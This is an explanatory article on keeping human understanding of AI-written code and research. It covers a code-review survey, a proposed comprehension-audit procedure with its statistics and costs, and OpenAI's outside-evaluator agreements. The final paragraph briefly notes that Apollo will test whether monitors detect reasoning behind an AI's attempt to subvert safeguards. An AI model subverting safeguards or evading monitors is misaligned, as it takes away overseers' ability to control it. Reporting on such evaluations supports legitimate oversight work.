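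Reviewers increasingly use AI in code review. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 79% of respondents used it to understand changes or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments autonomously. This creates some new work, since 89% check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. Interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they already have too much to review, but the results don't support the idea that it removes this problem.

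### Auditing whether anyone understood the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Independent experts would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to test directly how much they understand, because counting reviews and comments doesn't show how much a reviewer understood.

An auditor selects a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and studies it before telling the team. The team must then attend a meeting at short notice, so that its members can't learn the work just for the audit. They spend up to about ninety minutes explaining what they built, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. Different people can answer different questions, as long as someone on the team understands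 each important part.

The team needs thorough knowledge of the design, the code's behaviour and the process the team followed, and good familiarity with the results. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does when no one in the field knows. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause releases that depend on the contribution until the team fixes the gap. A team that fails repeatedly can have its authority to release anything suspended and its earlier releases withdrawn.

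Bodkin and colleagues use the same formula to calculate the number of audits as for close readings. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in ten would fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance. They estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from the company's staff, which is around 52 hours per audit. Audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but finding rare lapses would take far too many hours.

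An audit also tests the overseer more than the work. A team can understand an experiment thoroughly and still draw the wrong conclusion, and the rubric explicitly doesn't count an error of scientific judgement as a failure of comprehension. In the contract example, an auditor would ask the lawyer who approved the $2 million report how she knew that "fee" had its ordinary meaning. If she had never considered the question, the audit would expose the gap even if the figure happened to be right. Expecting such questions might make her read more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more.

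Nobody has tried the audits yet, and the first results could be hard to interpret. If a pilot found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well or the auditors might be asking the wrong questions, and even according to the proposal, there would be no way to tell which from the pilot. The auditors may also depend on the company for income or access, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

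Outside assessors can now get some of the necessary access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the evaluation, the access can include source code, training data and discussions with the researchers responsible. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Bodkin and colleagues had noted in October that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators included testing what the companies' own staff understand.
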